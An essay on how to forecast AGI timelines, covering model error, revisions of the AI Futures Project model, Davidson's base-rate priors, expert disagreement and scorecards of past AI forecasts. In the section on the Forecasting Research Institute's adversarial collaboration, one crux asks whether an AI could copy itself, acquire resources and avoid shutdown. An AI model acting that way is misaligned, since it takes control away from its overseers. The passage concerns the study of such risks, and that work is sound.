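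Simple arithmetic goes wrong more often than that. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Auditors found errors in roughly 88% of spreadsheets in real use. Ord and his co-authors think it reasonable to guess that a simple calculation has a one in a thousand chance of containing a slip. A simulation with 200 such calculations would then have an 18% chance of at least one slip, although many slips do no harm.

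They also describe a flawed argument about whether an American accelerator could destroy the Earth. Before it opened, physicists argued that the chance was below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it reported. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so finding a flaw in an argument doesn't by itself make the event likely.

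*Probing the Improbable* estimates the chance of failure by separating the background theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculations. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory but had left a reaction out of their model. The paper treats Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as a failure of theory, because nobody knew about radioactivity at the time. But his main mistake was to assume that the Earth's interior was solid, which was a failure of the model.

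A forecaster can estimate the three parts separately and multiply them. Suppose she is 85% confident in the theory that performance on coding tasks is a good guide to ability at AI research. If the theory is right, she is 75% confident that her model has roughly the right curve and inputs, and she is 95% confident that the code is correct. Her confidence in the whole is then about 61%, although none of her doubts was severe.

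A model only needs to be accurate enough for the question, not entirely correct. Engineers use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, although it fails for electrons. Similarly, a timeline model might be good enough to show that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is more likely to arrive in the next ten years than in the ten after that, but useless for choosing between 2027 and 2029. A forecaster should therefore trust the same model less on more precise questions.

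### How far one team's model moved

Hospitals and journals are a poor guide to AI forecasting. Successive versions of the same team's model give more direct evidence, because the team has to say what it changed. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model and compared it with the one behind *AI 2027*. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, or in September 2028 if not. The new model predicted one in December 2031, between three and five years later. The team divides the five-year difference from the January 2027 date as follows.

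| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| The leading company's computing power and workforce grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The authors write that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. New measurements directly account for only about 0.6 years of the delay. They showed that time horizons at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than the old settings implied.

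The authors hadn't noticed that their old model assumed software research never gets harder as researchers use up the easier discoveries. Correcting this accounts for part of the two-year delay in the first row. The old model also exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before the superhuman coder. Checking the code would have caught only the averaging mistake, which caused about half of this exaggeration. The rest came from an optimistic choice of method.

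When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, January 2027 was 21 months away and December 2031 was 80. Rebuilding the model multiplied the time left by almost four, or by about two for the version with a constant doubling time. If a similar model now gives a date 12 months away, a twofold error in either direction would put the true date between 6 and 24 months away, and a fourfold error would put it between 3 and 48. One revision is very little evidence, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the error. The newer model may contain fewer mistakes, but both versions relied on METR's time horizons, and comparing them can't reveal an error they share.

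Changing one assumption within the new model can matter as much as rebuilding it. When Daniel Kokotajlo replaced his shrinking doubling times with a constant one, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he set the constant doubling time to the faster pace of recent years, about four months, the forecast moved back to 2030.

A comparison between versions of a forecast has to use the same kind of figure for each. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists newspaper articles that compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new model's output with median settings. The forecasters' own medians for AI better than top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI) had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 for Kokotajlo, and from 2031 to the start of 2035 for Lifland. Kokotajlo wrote in the comments on the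 AI Futures Project's announcement that his shift for full coding automation was more like 2027 to 2029. One reader replied that such a large change had made them trust the group less. The change is a fair reason to trust the model's exact dates less, but not to trust the group less than one that never publishes its revisions, since nobody can tell how far that group's models have moved.

Lifland had already allowed for such errors. In April 2025, the two versions of the old model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, partly because he thought the model might be wrong or leave something out. In December, he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate than the old model's forecasts, and he moved the new model's median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. Kokotajlo used his own settings, kept the resulting median, and widened the range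 in both directions. He gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of not arriving by 2050.

The next revisions were toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project reported that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR, a more demanding milestone than the superhuman coder, would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the original model's dates will prove more accurate than Lifland's more cautious one. Kokotajlo's wider range allowed for errors in either direction, which is safer unless a forecaster has a specific reason to think the model's dates are too early or too late.

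The November post says modelling errors are "very unlikely" to have undermined its main conclusions. New data drove this revision much more than it drove the December 2025 one, which supports that confidence. But the post's authors wrote it quickly, and the people who built the earlier model hadn't noticed one of its important assumptions.

### Setting the trust and the fallback

Forecasters often adjust a model's output without saying how much they trust the model or what their fallback forecast would be if it were wrong. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model's output for Brendan Halstead was a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. The formula gives those results if he trusts the model at 80% and has fallbacks of 20% and 40%, but also if he trusts it at 60% and has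 fallbacks of 45% and 65%. A reader can't tell which is closer to his view. If someone found a fatal bug in the model, his forecast for 2030 would fall to 20% in the first case and 45% in the second.

The formula also makes it easy to reach a preferred answer. If a model gives a probability of 90%, a sceptic with 20% trust in it and a fallback estimate of 5% gets 22%. An enthusiast with 90% trust and a fallback of 60% gets 87%. Either may have chosen the two numbers honestly, or may have worked backwards from the answer they wanted.

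The fallback should rest on evidence that would still hold if the model were wrong, such as base rates or the views of people who never used the model. A forecaster who relies on the dates of colleagues who use the same model counts that model twice. She also shouldn't set the fallback at zero, because an unsound model may have underestimated the pace of progress. Ord and his co-authors regard the fallback as the hardest part of the formula to estimate. They think few people would claim to have much idea of its value for the Large Hadron Collider.

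The fallback can be easy to set when an event would be unlikely no matter what the mistake was. Even if someone has miscalculated the chance of a particular lottery ticket winning, the ticket will almost certainly lose. A model's estimate of one in ten million therefore needs much less correction for a lottery than for a new technology.

A forecaster can keep a model's results from influencing how much she trusts it by writing down her level of trust before she runs it. The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried something similar in August 2026, when they chose most of their settings without looking at the results. They admit they may still have favoured settings that confirmed their existing views. Lifland also looked at the results of a simpler version before choosing some of his settings.

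A surprising result can be a good reason to trust a model less. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident that her model was sound before she ran it. She thought a sound model had a 10% chance of giving a date as early as the one she got, and an unsound model a 40% chance, because bugs often produce extreme results. The probability that the model is sound and gives such an early date is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that it is unsound and gives one is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. These are equal, so her confidence that the model is sound falls to 50%. If she thinks bugs also often produce very late dates, a very late date should lower her confidence too.

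Trust in the model should also be lower for forecasts further ahead. The AI Futures Project suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will last about as long as it already has. But simply lowering the trust for later years can give impossible results. Suppose a model gives 90% by 2032 and 95% by 2040, the fallbacks are 20% and 35%, and the forecaster's trust in the model is 80% for 2032 and 50% for 2040. The formula then gives 76% by 2032 and 65% by 2040. This is impossible because anything that has happened by 2032 has also happened by 2040.

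She mistakenly used the same fallback whether the model was wrong from the start or became wrong only after 2032. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the model holds until 2032 and then fails, and in that case the event already has a 90% chance of having happened by then. Treating this as a separate case raises her total for 2040 to at least 81%.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, argues for limiting the influence of shaky arguments as well as discounting them. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes her best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the question from several perspectives, asks what each implies, and gives more weight to the more robust ones. Karnofsky calls a perspective robust if its conclusion would probably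 stay the same if he learned more.

He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar. She cuts her estimate for the space charity by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts favour the other charity, and by 95% because similar charities have a worse record. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the possible future population is so large that the space charity may still win. A cluster thinker treats the same calculation as one weak reason to support the space charity, and chooses the vaccine charity because several firmer considerations support it.

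The formula already sets such a limit for probabilities. A model trusted at 60% can add at most 60 percentage points to the final answer, because no probability exceeds 100%. The two methods differ most when someone multiplies a probability by an enormous benefit or harm, because benefits and harms have no maximum size. Karnofsky defends cluster thinking as a way to make better decisions, but says it often leaves a person without a definite belief about the question, so a forecaster who has to publish a probability still needs the formula or something like it.

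Karnofsky's main reason for the limit is that one bad estimate can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson based his case for paying for cryonics on ten propositions, giving each a 50–80% chance of being true. If the right figure for one were one in 100,000, his result would be completely wrong. Karnofsky also observes that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models. If one model's output differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the system's designers would suspect a coding error. He also thinks expert opinion is often a good guide to what a person would conclude from arguments they haven't thought of.

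He also imagines a drunk man who thinks of a clever argument for jumping from a height. The man could give the argument less weight because he is drunk, but he would have to decide how much less with the same impaired judgement, so a fixed limit protects him better.

These reasons are persuasive for unusual and irreversible actions, but less so for dates. A model's forecast can be too early because it omits a condition for AGI, or too late because it omits a route to AGI, so limiting the model's weight can push a forecaster away from the truth in either direction. Most of Karnofsky's case consists of thought experiments and general impressions. Tetlock's finding that foxes forecast better offers some empirical support, though they may have done so for other reasons.

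A limit can also give too little weight to an important argument that is correct. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a survey that puts AGI by 2030 at 10%, a historical comparison that gives 5%, and a detailed model that gives 95%. Her average is 37%, and if the model is right, she will prepare for the wrong future. Karnofsky admits he has made this kind of mistake. At first he resisted arguments for giving aid to poorer countries, for letting more people work abroad and for taking certain global catastrophes seriously, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He later decided that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had realised.

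GiveWell therefore uses sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice. Karnofsky even thinks the world has a greater shortage of sequence thinking than of cluster thinking, since most people stay too close to conventional opinion. Someone who wants him to give an argument more weight has to reduce the uncertainty in it, for instance by investigating its weakest input or reaching the same conclusion with a very different model. Showing that it has no obvious flaw isn't enough. This demand is reasonable if the person limiting an argument's weight says what evidence would raise the limit, because otherwise no argument for an unusual date could succeed.

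### When averaging is worse than choosing

Averaging models limits the damage from a bad one, but it also weakens a good one. Ben and Cleo, the weather forecasters with Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.73, show both effects. Cleo's forecasts are always the reverse of Ben's, so averaging them gives 50% every day and a score of 0.25, much worse than Ben's. But someone who didn't know which of them to trust and tossed a coin to choose would do even worse, with an expected score of 0.41.

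Choosing the forecaster who seems better beats a simple average only if the chooser is more than 75% sure of being right. At exactly 75%, both methods have an expected score of 0.25, where lower is better. Weighting the forecasts by that confidence does better than either. If the favoured forecaster gives 90% and the other gives 10%, the weighted average is 70% and the expected score is 0.21. The formula for model error is the same kind of weighted average, with the fallback replacing the second forecaster. It therefore makes sense to choose a single model only when a forecaster is nearly certain which one is right, as engineers often are.

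Some models should get no weight. Forecasters shouldn't average the results of faulty code with those of the corrected version, or combine a forecast of AI that writes software with one of AI that can do every job. They should also average the probabilities for each year rather than the dates. If one model's forecast centers on 2028 and another's on 2050, the average date is 2039, which is unlikely under both models. Averaging the probabilities keeps a peak near each date.

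Averaging models can also mislead when some are near-copies, because five versions of one model together get more weight than a single better one. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* combined three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and company revenue. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three gave similar dates "independently". But each method only estimated how advanced AI must be to count as an automated coder. The same larger model then turned all three estimates into dates, so averaging the dates can't correct an error in that model.

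## Comparing a forecast with base rates and with other forecasters

To catch an error that all her models share, a forecaster needs a check that doesn't rely on any of them. She can look at how often comparable things have happened, or at the forecasts of well-informed people who reached them differently. She can also use either answer as a fallback.

### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone isolated since 1956, the year a conference at Dartmouth launched AI as a field. Once a year this person hears how many researchers work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. By AGI, Davidson meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asked what chance of AGI by 2036 this person should give.

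The classic answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 64 years without AGI to 2020, the chance for the next year is 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. Davidson rejected the rule because it also gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed so quickly, and someone who starts out far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

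He replaced the rule with a more general one:

chance of success next year = 1/(N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success a sensible person would have given the first year of research, n is the number of failed years since, and v controls how quickly failures lower her estimate. Suppose she started at 1/100 and has seen 50 failures. With v at 0.1 her estimate falls to 1/600, which Davidson thinks is much too large a drop, since the failures were never very surprising. With v at 10 it falls only to 1/105, and to 1/110 after 100 failures, which he thinks is too small a drop. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and the figures below use 1 unless otherwise noted.

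Davidson's central guess for the first year was 1/300. After 70 failures, from 1956 to 2026, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370. The chance of ten more failures is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

so the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%.

Seventy years of failure lowered the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who gave AGI a 1/10 chance in the first year would have had to come down to 1/80. The long wait is therefore a good argument against people who always expected AGI to be easy, but anyone who is very doubtful today must have another reason.

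### What evidence supplies the factor?

The isolated person in Davidson's story knows nothing about what AI systems can do. A forecaster who does know can start from the 2.6% figure and work out how strong her evidence must be to support her own forecast. A 2.6% chance means odds of 10:369, so she needs a Bayes factor of about 37 to reach 50%, or 1:1. If she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within one year, she is claiming a Bayes factor of 369.

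We can ask the same question of published forecasts, though only roughly, because their milestones differ from Davidson's. Multiplying the Forecasting Research Institute's two medians gave about a 40% chance that a panel of experts would agree by 2050 that AGI exists. Davidson's formula gives 6% by then, so even this forecast, which most people would consider late, implies evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about 10. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% for AI better than top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI) before 2028 implies a factor of between about 200 and 700, if we treat the time left as a year. Someone who gives AGI only a 1% chance within ten years must also think the evidence favors her view: that what she has seen of AI since 1956 is 2.7 times as likely if AGI is more than ten years away than if it is closer.

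None of these factors is absurd, because evidence about AI systems could be very strong and Davidson deliberately left all of it out. But the forecaster should be able to explain where her factor comes from. Suppose she thinks that AI's recent results in mathematics are three times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. She puts METR's report on Anthropic at four times as likely and the growth in AI companies' revenue at three times. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 36, which is almost enough to bring her forecast to 50%.

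She can multiply the factors like this only if each piece of evidence would be just as surprising once she knew the others, and it probably wouldn't be. If AI can solve hard problems and speed up research, companies will pay for it whether AGI is near or not, so the factor for revenue might be only 1.2. The combined factor is then 14, and her probability is 28%.

### How far the starting point moves

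The forecast depends heavily on the first-year chance, which Davidson could not measure directly. He estimated it using four reference classes, groups of cases that resemble AGI in some respect. The table applies his conclusion from each class to the ten years from 2026.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI within ten years | Bayes factor needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
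| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build: optimistic reading | 1/50 | 7.8% | 12 |
| The same class: conservative reading | 1/300 | 2.6% | 37 |
| The same class: lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.3% | 307 |
| Well-known unsolved conjectures in mathematics | About 1/170 | 4.0% | 24 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% | Above 20 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% | Above 17 |

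Davidson considers the class of ambitious technologies the most relevant. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, which his conservative reading tries to allow for. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. For technologies that transformed society, he had to assume that history contains only two examples. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

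The starting date matters less, because a year of ancient history contained very little technological progress. Counting failures from 1956, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4.2%. Someone might argue that the count should begin in 5000 BC, since people have been trying to automate their work since the first cities. If every year counts equally, that earlier start cuts the chance to 0.2%. But when Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technical progress, those centuries added up to only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance was around 3%.

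Counting something other than years makes more difference. If AI depends on computing power, a trial could be a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. A tenfold increase contains about 231 such trials, so a few years of rapid growth count for more than decades of slow growth. With central assumptions, this version gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, and a similar one based on researchers' working years gave 8%. Davidson averaged the three versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. Knowing that AGI hadn't arrived by 2025 lowers the 8% to 4.6%, and getting from there to 50% would require multiplying the odds by about 21. His central case assumed that nobody would spend more than $1 billion on computing power to develop an AI system by 2036, so anyone using the computing-power version today needs newer figures.

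Optimism about the early years can even lower the final forecast. In the discussion under the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson considers someone who gives a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. By 2020, the rule has failed so badly that the probability of AGI being impossible has risen above 90%, leaving a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036. If the same person had started with a first-year chance of 1/100, the probability of AGI being impossible would have risen only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6.3%.

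The model also assumes that every year has the same chance of success, which is plainly false for a project that must pass through stages. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, argued that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning and that the result is useless. Davidson had partly answered this in his report with a second model, in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the two models' estimates were within a factor of two of each other, because neither model includes any information about how many steps remain.

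Hindsight is a more awkward problem. Davidson chose his first-year chance in 2021, knowing that 64 years had passed without AGI, and he admits in the forum discussion that this may have made his range too low. It is just as easy now to make the opposite mistake, by choosing 1/50 because AI has recently improved so fast and then counting that improvement again as evidence.

### Which cases are alike?

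Base rates are known to work well on problems where past cases closely resemble the new one. In an experiment published in 2002, the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked some people to describe their Christmas shopping plans in detail. This group expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Students who expected to hand in their work ten days early handed it in one day early, and when asked about earlier assignments, they said they usually finished one day early. Their forecast would have been far more accurate if they had used that figure.

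Psychologists call it the outside view when a forecaster ignores the particulars of a case, and AI forecasters often appeal to it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the phrase had come to cover a mix of different methods. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had since heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to a crowd, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. His list of methods that people call the inside view is just as varied, and Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appears on both lists.

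Kokotajlo likes most of these methods and strongly recommends reference classes. He objects that a hunch gets the credibility of a tested method when both are called the "outside view". He guesses that only about a fifth of people who use the phrase have a reference class in mind. When someone told him that the outside view made a claim unlikely, he would ask what they meant. Sometimes they had a set of cases with data (he cites Davidson's four classes as an example), and sometimes the claim just seemed weird to them. He suggests naming the method instead, which takes no extra effort and lets the listener know what to check.

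He also argues that the lack of any earlier arrival of AGI makes base rates less useful, though it is often given as a reason to rely on them. If AGI had arrived many times before, we could use those cases to forecast the next arrival very well. Without them, the forecaster has to decide which other events count as similar, and her theory of AI will shape that decision. Someone who sees AI as one more useful technology will compare it with electricity, while someone who sees it as a new intelligent species will compare it with the appearance of humans, and each can accuse the other of ignoring the base rate.

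This weakens the check, but it is still useful. In Davidson's table, classes as different as mathematical conjectures and transformative technologies gave ten-year chances mostly between 2% and 8%. Whichever of these classes she prefers, a forecaster who says 50% needs evidence that multiplies the odds by at least ten or so, unless she can name a class that makes AGI look much easier. She shouldn't rely on the difference between a factor of 12 and a factor of 37.

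### Ord's case for a wide distribution

A forecaster can also compare her date with other people's. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's essay that we should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a distribution that covers most of their answers, and stop asking whether short or long timelines are right.

One premise is that experts disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a narrow range. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI equivalent to a country full of geniuses might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both had studied the question for years. Someone who holds a narrow range must believe that equally well-informed people rarely see the matter more clearly than she does, but Ord says they do half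 the time. Experts also come from different fields, and nobody can judge all their evidence.

Ord's other premise is that many experts are very uncertain themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each published a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable approach. In a collection of leading forecasts from the same year, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

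If one forecaster gives AGI by 2030 an 80% chance and another gives it 10%, a third person who can't tell which is better informed should say 45%. Ord's argument is persuasive in a case like this, but real experts are rarely equally well informed. The METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic know things about its research that other forecasters don't, so the others are not their peers on that subject.

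Many experts were very uncertain in 2023, but that doesn't show they should be as uncertain now. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues put around half of their probability for TED-AI before 2028. Anyone who averages expert opinion has to include that forecast, which moves a lot of probability into the next year. Disagreement among experts is a reason for a wide distribution, but it doesn't determine where the middle should be.

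A wide distribution isn't neutral either. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance within five years. Davidson's formula gives AGI a 1.3% chance over the same period, so moving from that base rate to Ord's forecast takes a Bayes factor of about 18. Ord could probably defend that, but he would need evidence about AI, just as people with narrower distributions do.

Deferring to other forecasters can also distort the average forecast by counting some people's evidence more than once. Suppose three forecasters' own analyses lead them to 20%, 20% and 80%, which average 40%. If the third publishes first and the other two move halfway toward her before publishing, a newcomer sees 50%, 50% and 80%, which average 60%. Kokotajlo suggests the term "independent impression" for what a person would believe if she deferred to nobody. If forecasters published their independent impressions beside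 their final forecasts, newcomers could average the independent impressions and count each person's evidence once.

### Yudkowsky's case against deferring

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, wrote *Inadequate Equilibria* to argue that people defer too much. He accepts the Christmas experiments and Tetlock's finding that experts with one big theory forecast badly, but he thinks people draw the wrong lesson from them and stop building theories altogether.

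Yudkowsky describes the founder of a start-up who thought his company should not expect to outgrow the average firm in a related industry. He disguises both products, calling the founder's "snowshoes" and the established industry's "flippers". Customers used snowshoes quite differently from flippers, and the new company had little direct competition. Yudkowsky wanted the founder to work out how many people would be better off with the new product, but the founder felt that this was fantasy. Yudkowsky thought the founder was relying on the average of a badly matched reference class instead of thinking about his own customers.

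He argues that base rates give better forecasts when causes are similar from case to case, people tend to be too optimistic, and unforeseen trouble is common. They fail when the causes are new. Engineers, for example, worked out the path of the first moon rocket from physics, before any similar flight existed to learn from. In such cases, two people who each insist on their own reference class can only repeat themselves, which he calls "reference class tennis".

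Yudkowsky wants people to test their theories by predicting results before they see them, and to give up a theory quickly when it fails. He concedes that most people are bad at giving theories up, and that someone who can't do it might be better off without any.

That concession matters a lot for AI timelines, because someone who predicts TED-AI in 2028 or in 2060 may not learn for years that their theory was wrong. Yudkowsky's argument justifies building a model when no reference class fits, but not ignoring informed people who disagree with the model, unless it has already predicted something they got wrong.

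### When sceptics and worriers talked for two months

If forecasters disagree because they have heard different arguments, they should converge after talking at length. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with people who disagreed about the danger from AI. In 2022 it held a tournament on risks to humanity. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. The two groups ended far apart on several risks, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project to find out why.

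The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, split into a concerned group of experts and a sceptical group made up mostly of superforecasters. They studied and debated each other's arguments and looked together for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds about the rest of the century.

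The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The sceptics gave 0.12%. A sceptic would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 200 to reach the concerned group's view. Neither group moved far toward the other during the project.

Answering the cruxes wasn't expected to narrow the disagreement much either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point on average.

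The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics put the probability of a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including a very large fall in population or well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The sceptics expected AI to take longer to become far more capable than people, and expected society to respond better in the meantime.

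The researchers traced part of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and wanted strong evidence before believing in drastic change. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. In effect, the sceptics started from a base rate and the concerned participants from a model, and each group thought its own starting point was the natural one.

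*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. But people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its safety, so the survey can't show that knowledge produces worry. Ignorance also can't explain much of a disagreement that remained after two months of debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what prominent optimists and pessimists had said on a popular podcast. In line with the Institute's findings, it found that they mostly differed over causes and predictions, with moral values playing a smaller part.

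The Institute chose its participants because they disagreed, so people nearer the middle might well have moved more. Even so, the result gives less reason to hope that discussion will settle the date of AGI. It also complicates Ord's advice. Someone who averages the two groups gets about 10%, which nobody in either group would have recognised as their own forecast. That person still has to decide how much to trust the rule that change is usually slow and how much to trust long arguments. The participants couldn't agree on that, despite having far more time to think about it.

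### Who has been right so far

Argument doesn't settle the matter, so it makes sense to check whose forecasts have come true. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Benjamin Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a real possibility. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred. He suggests that when a company head says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months.

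Most of his comparisons come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which he joined in August 2025. The Institute's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. A second scorecard, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, covers 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025. The table combines results from both.

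| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), end of 2025 | 88% (survey median) | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% | Epoch AI |
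| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey median) | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd himself) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd himself) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
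| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

Where the sources overlap, they agree that the FrontierMath score was 40% at the end of 2025 and that forecasters badly underestimated revenue. The AI Digest group did much better on benchmarks than the people Todd describes. Its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Todd, writing more than half a year later, expected a lower score for the end of 2026.

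Half of the AI Digest group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. They were probably more enthusiastic about AI than almost any other group of forecasters, yet they still underestimated revenue by half. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But many of them assumed revenue would double or triple each year, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion even from the correct figure, while actual revenue grew nearly fivefold.

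Mathematics surprised people most. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed it. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd thinks he made two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, but he now considers it as big as a rise from 10% to 20%. Counting each doubling of the score as an equal step works for low scores but not for high ones, since 60% can't double. Doubling the odds works for both, taking 2% to about 4%, 10% to about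 18%, and 60% to 75%.

### How much the record proves

Todd chose which of his past statements to include and assessed their accuracy himself. Some were informal, such as a list of what "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. He judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow. He is open about his mistakes, but they all support the article's main claim.

Half of all outcomes should beat a median forecast, so a forecast isn't wrong just because the outcome beat it. A fairer test is how often results fall outside the range a forecaster gave. For Todd's five formal forecasts, three results fell inside his range and two were far above it. If these were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. His misses are more informative when combined with other forecasters' misses, but they are not independent,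 because the faster pace of 2024 unexpectedly continued and raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use all at once.

Benchmarks are also a selected sample. Researchers build them around skills that AI companies are working on, and organisers of forecasting surveys choose benchmarks whose scores seem likely to change, so skills such as roof repair are left out. A person who underestimated progress on every benchmark in a survey may still have judged the rest of AI progress quite well. The panel's results need careful reading too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* includes a correction to one question, after titotal pointed out that the question had asked members to predict what the panel would later judge.

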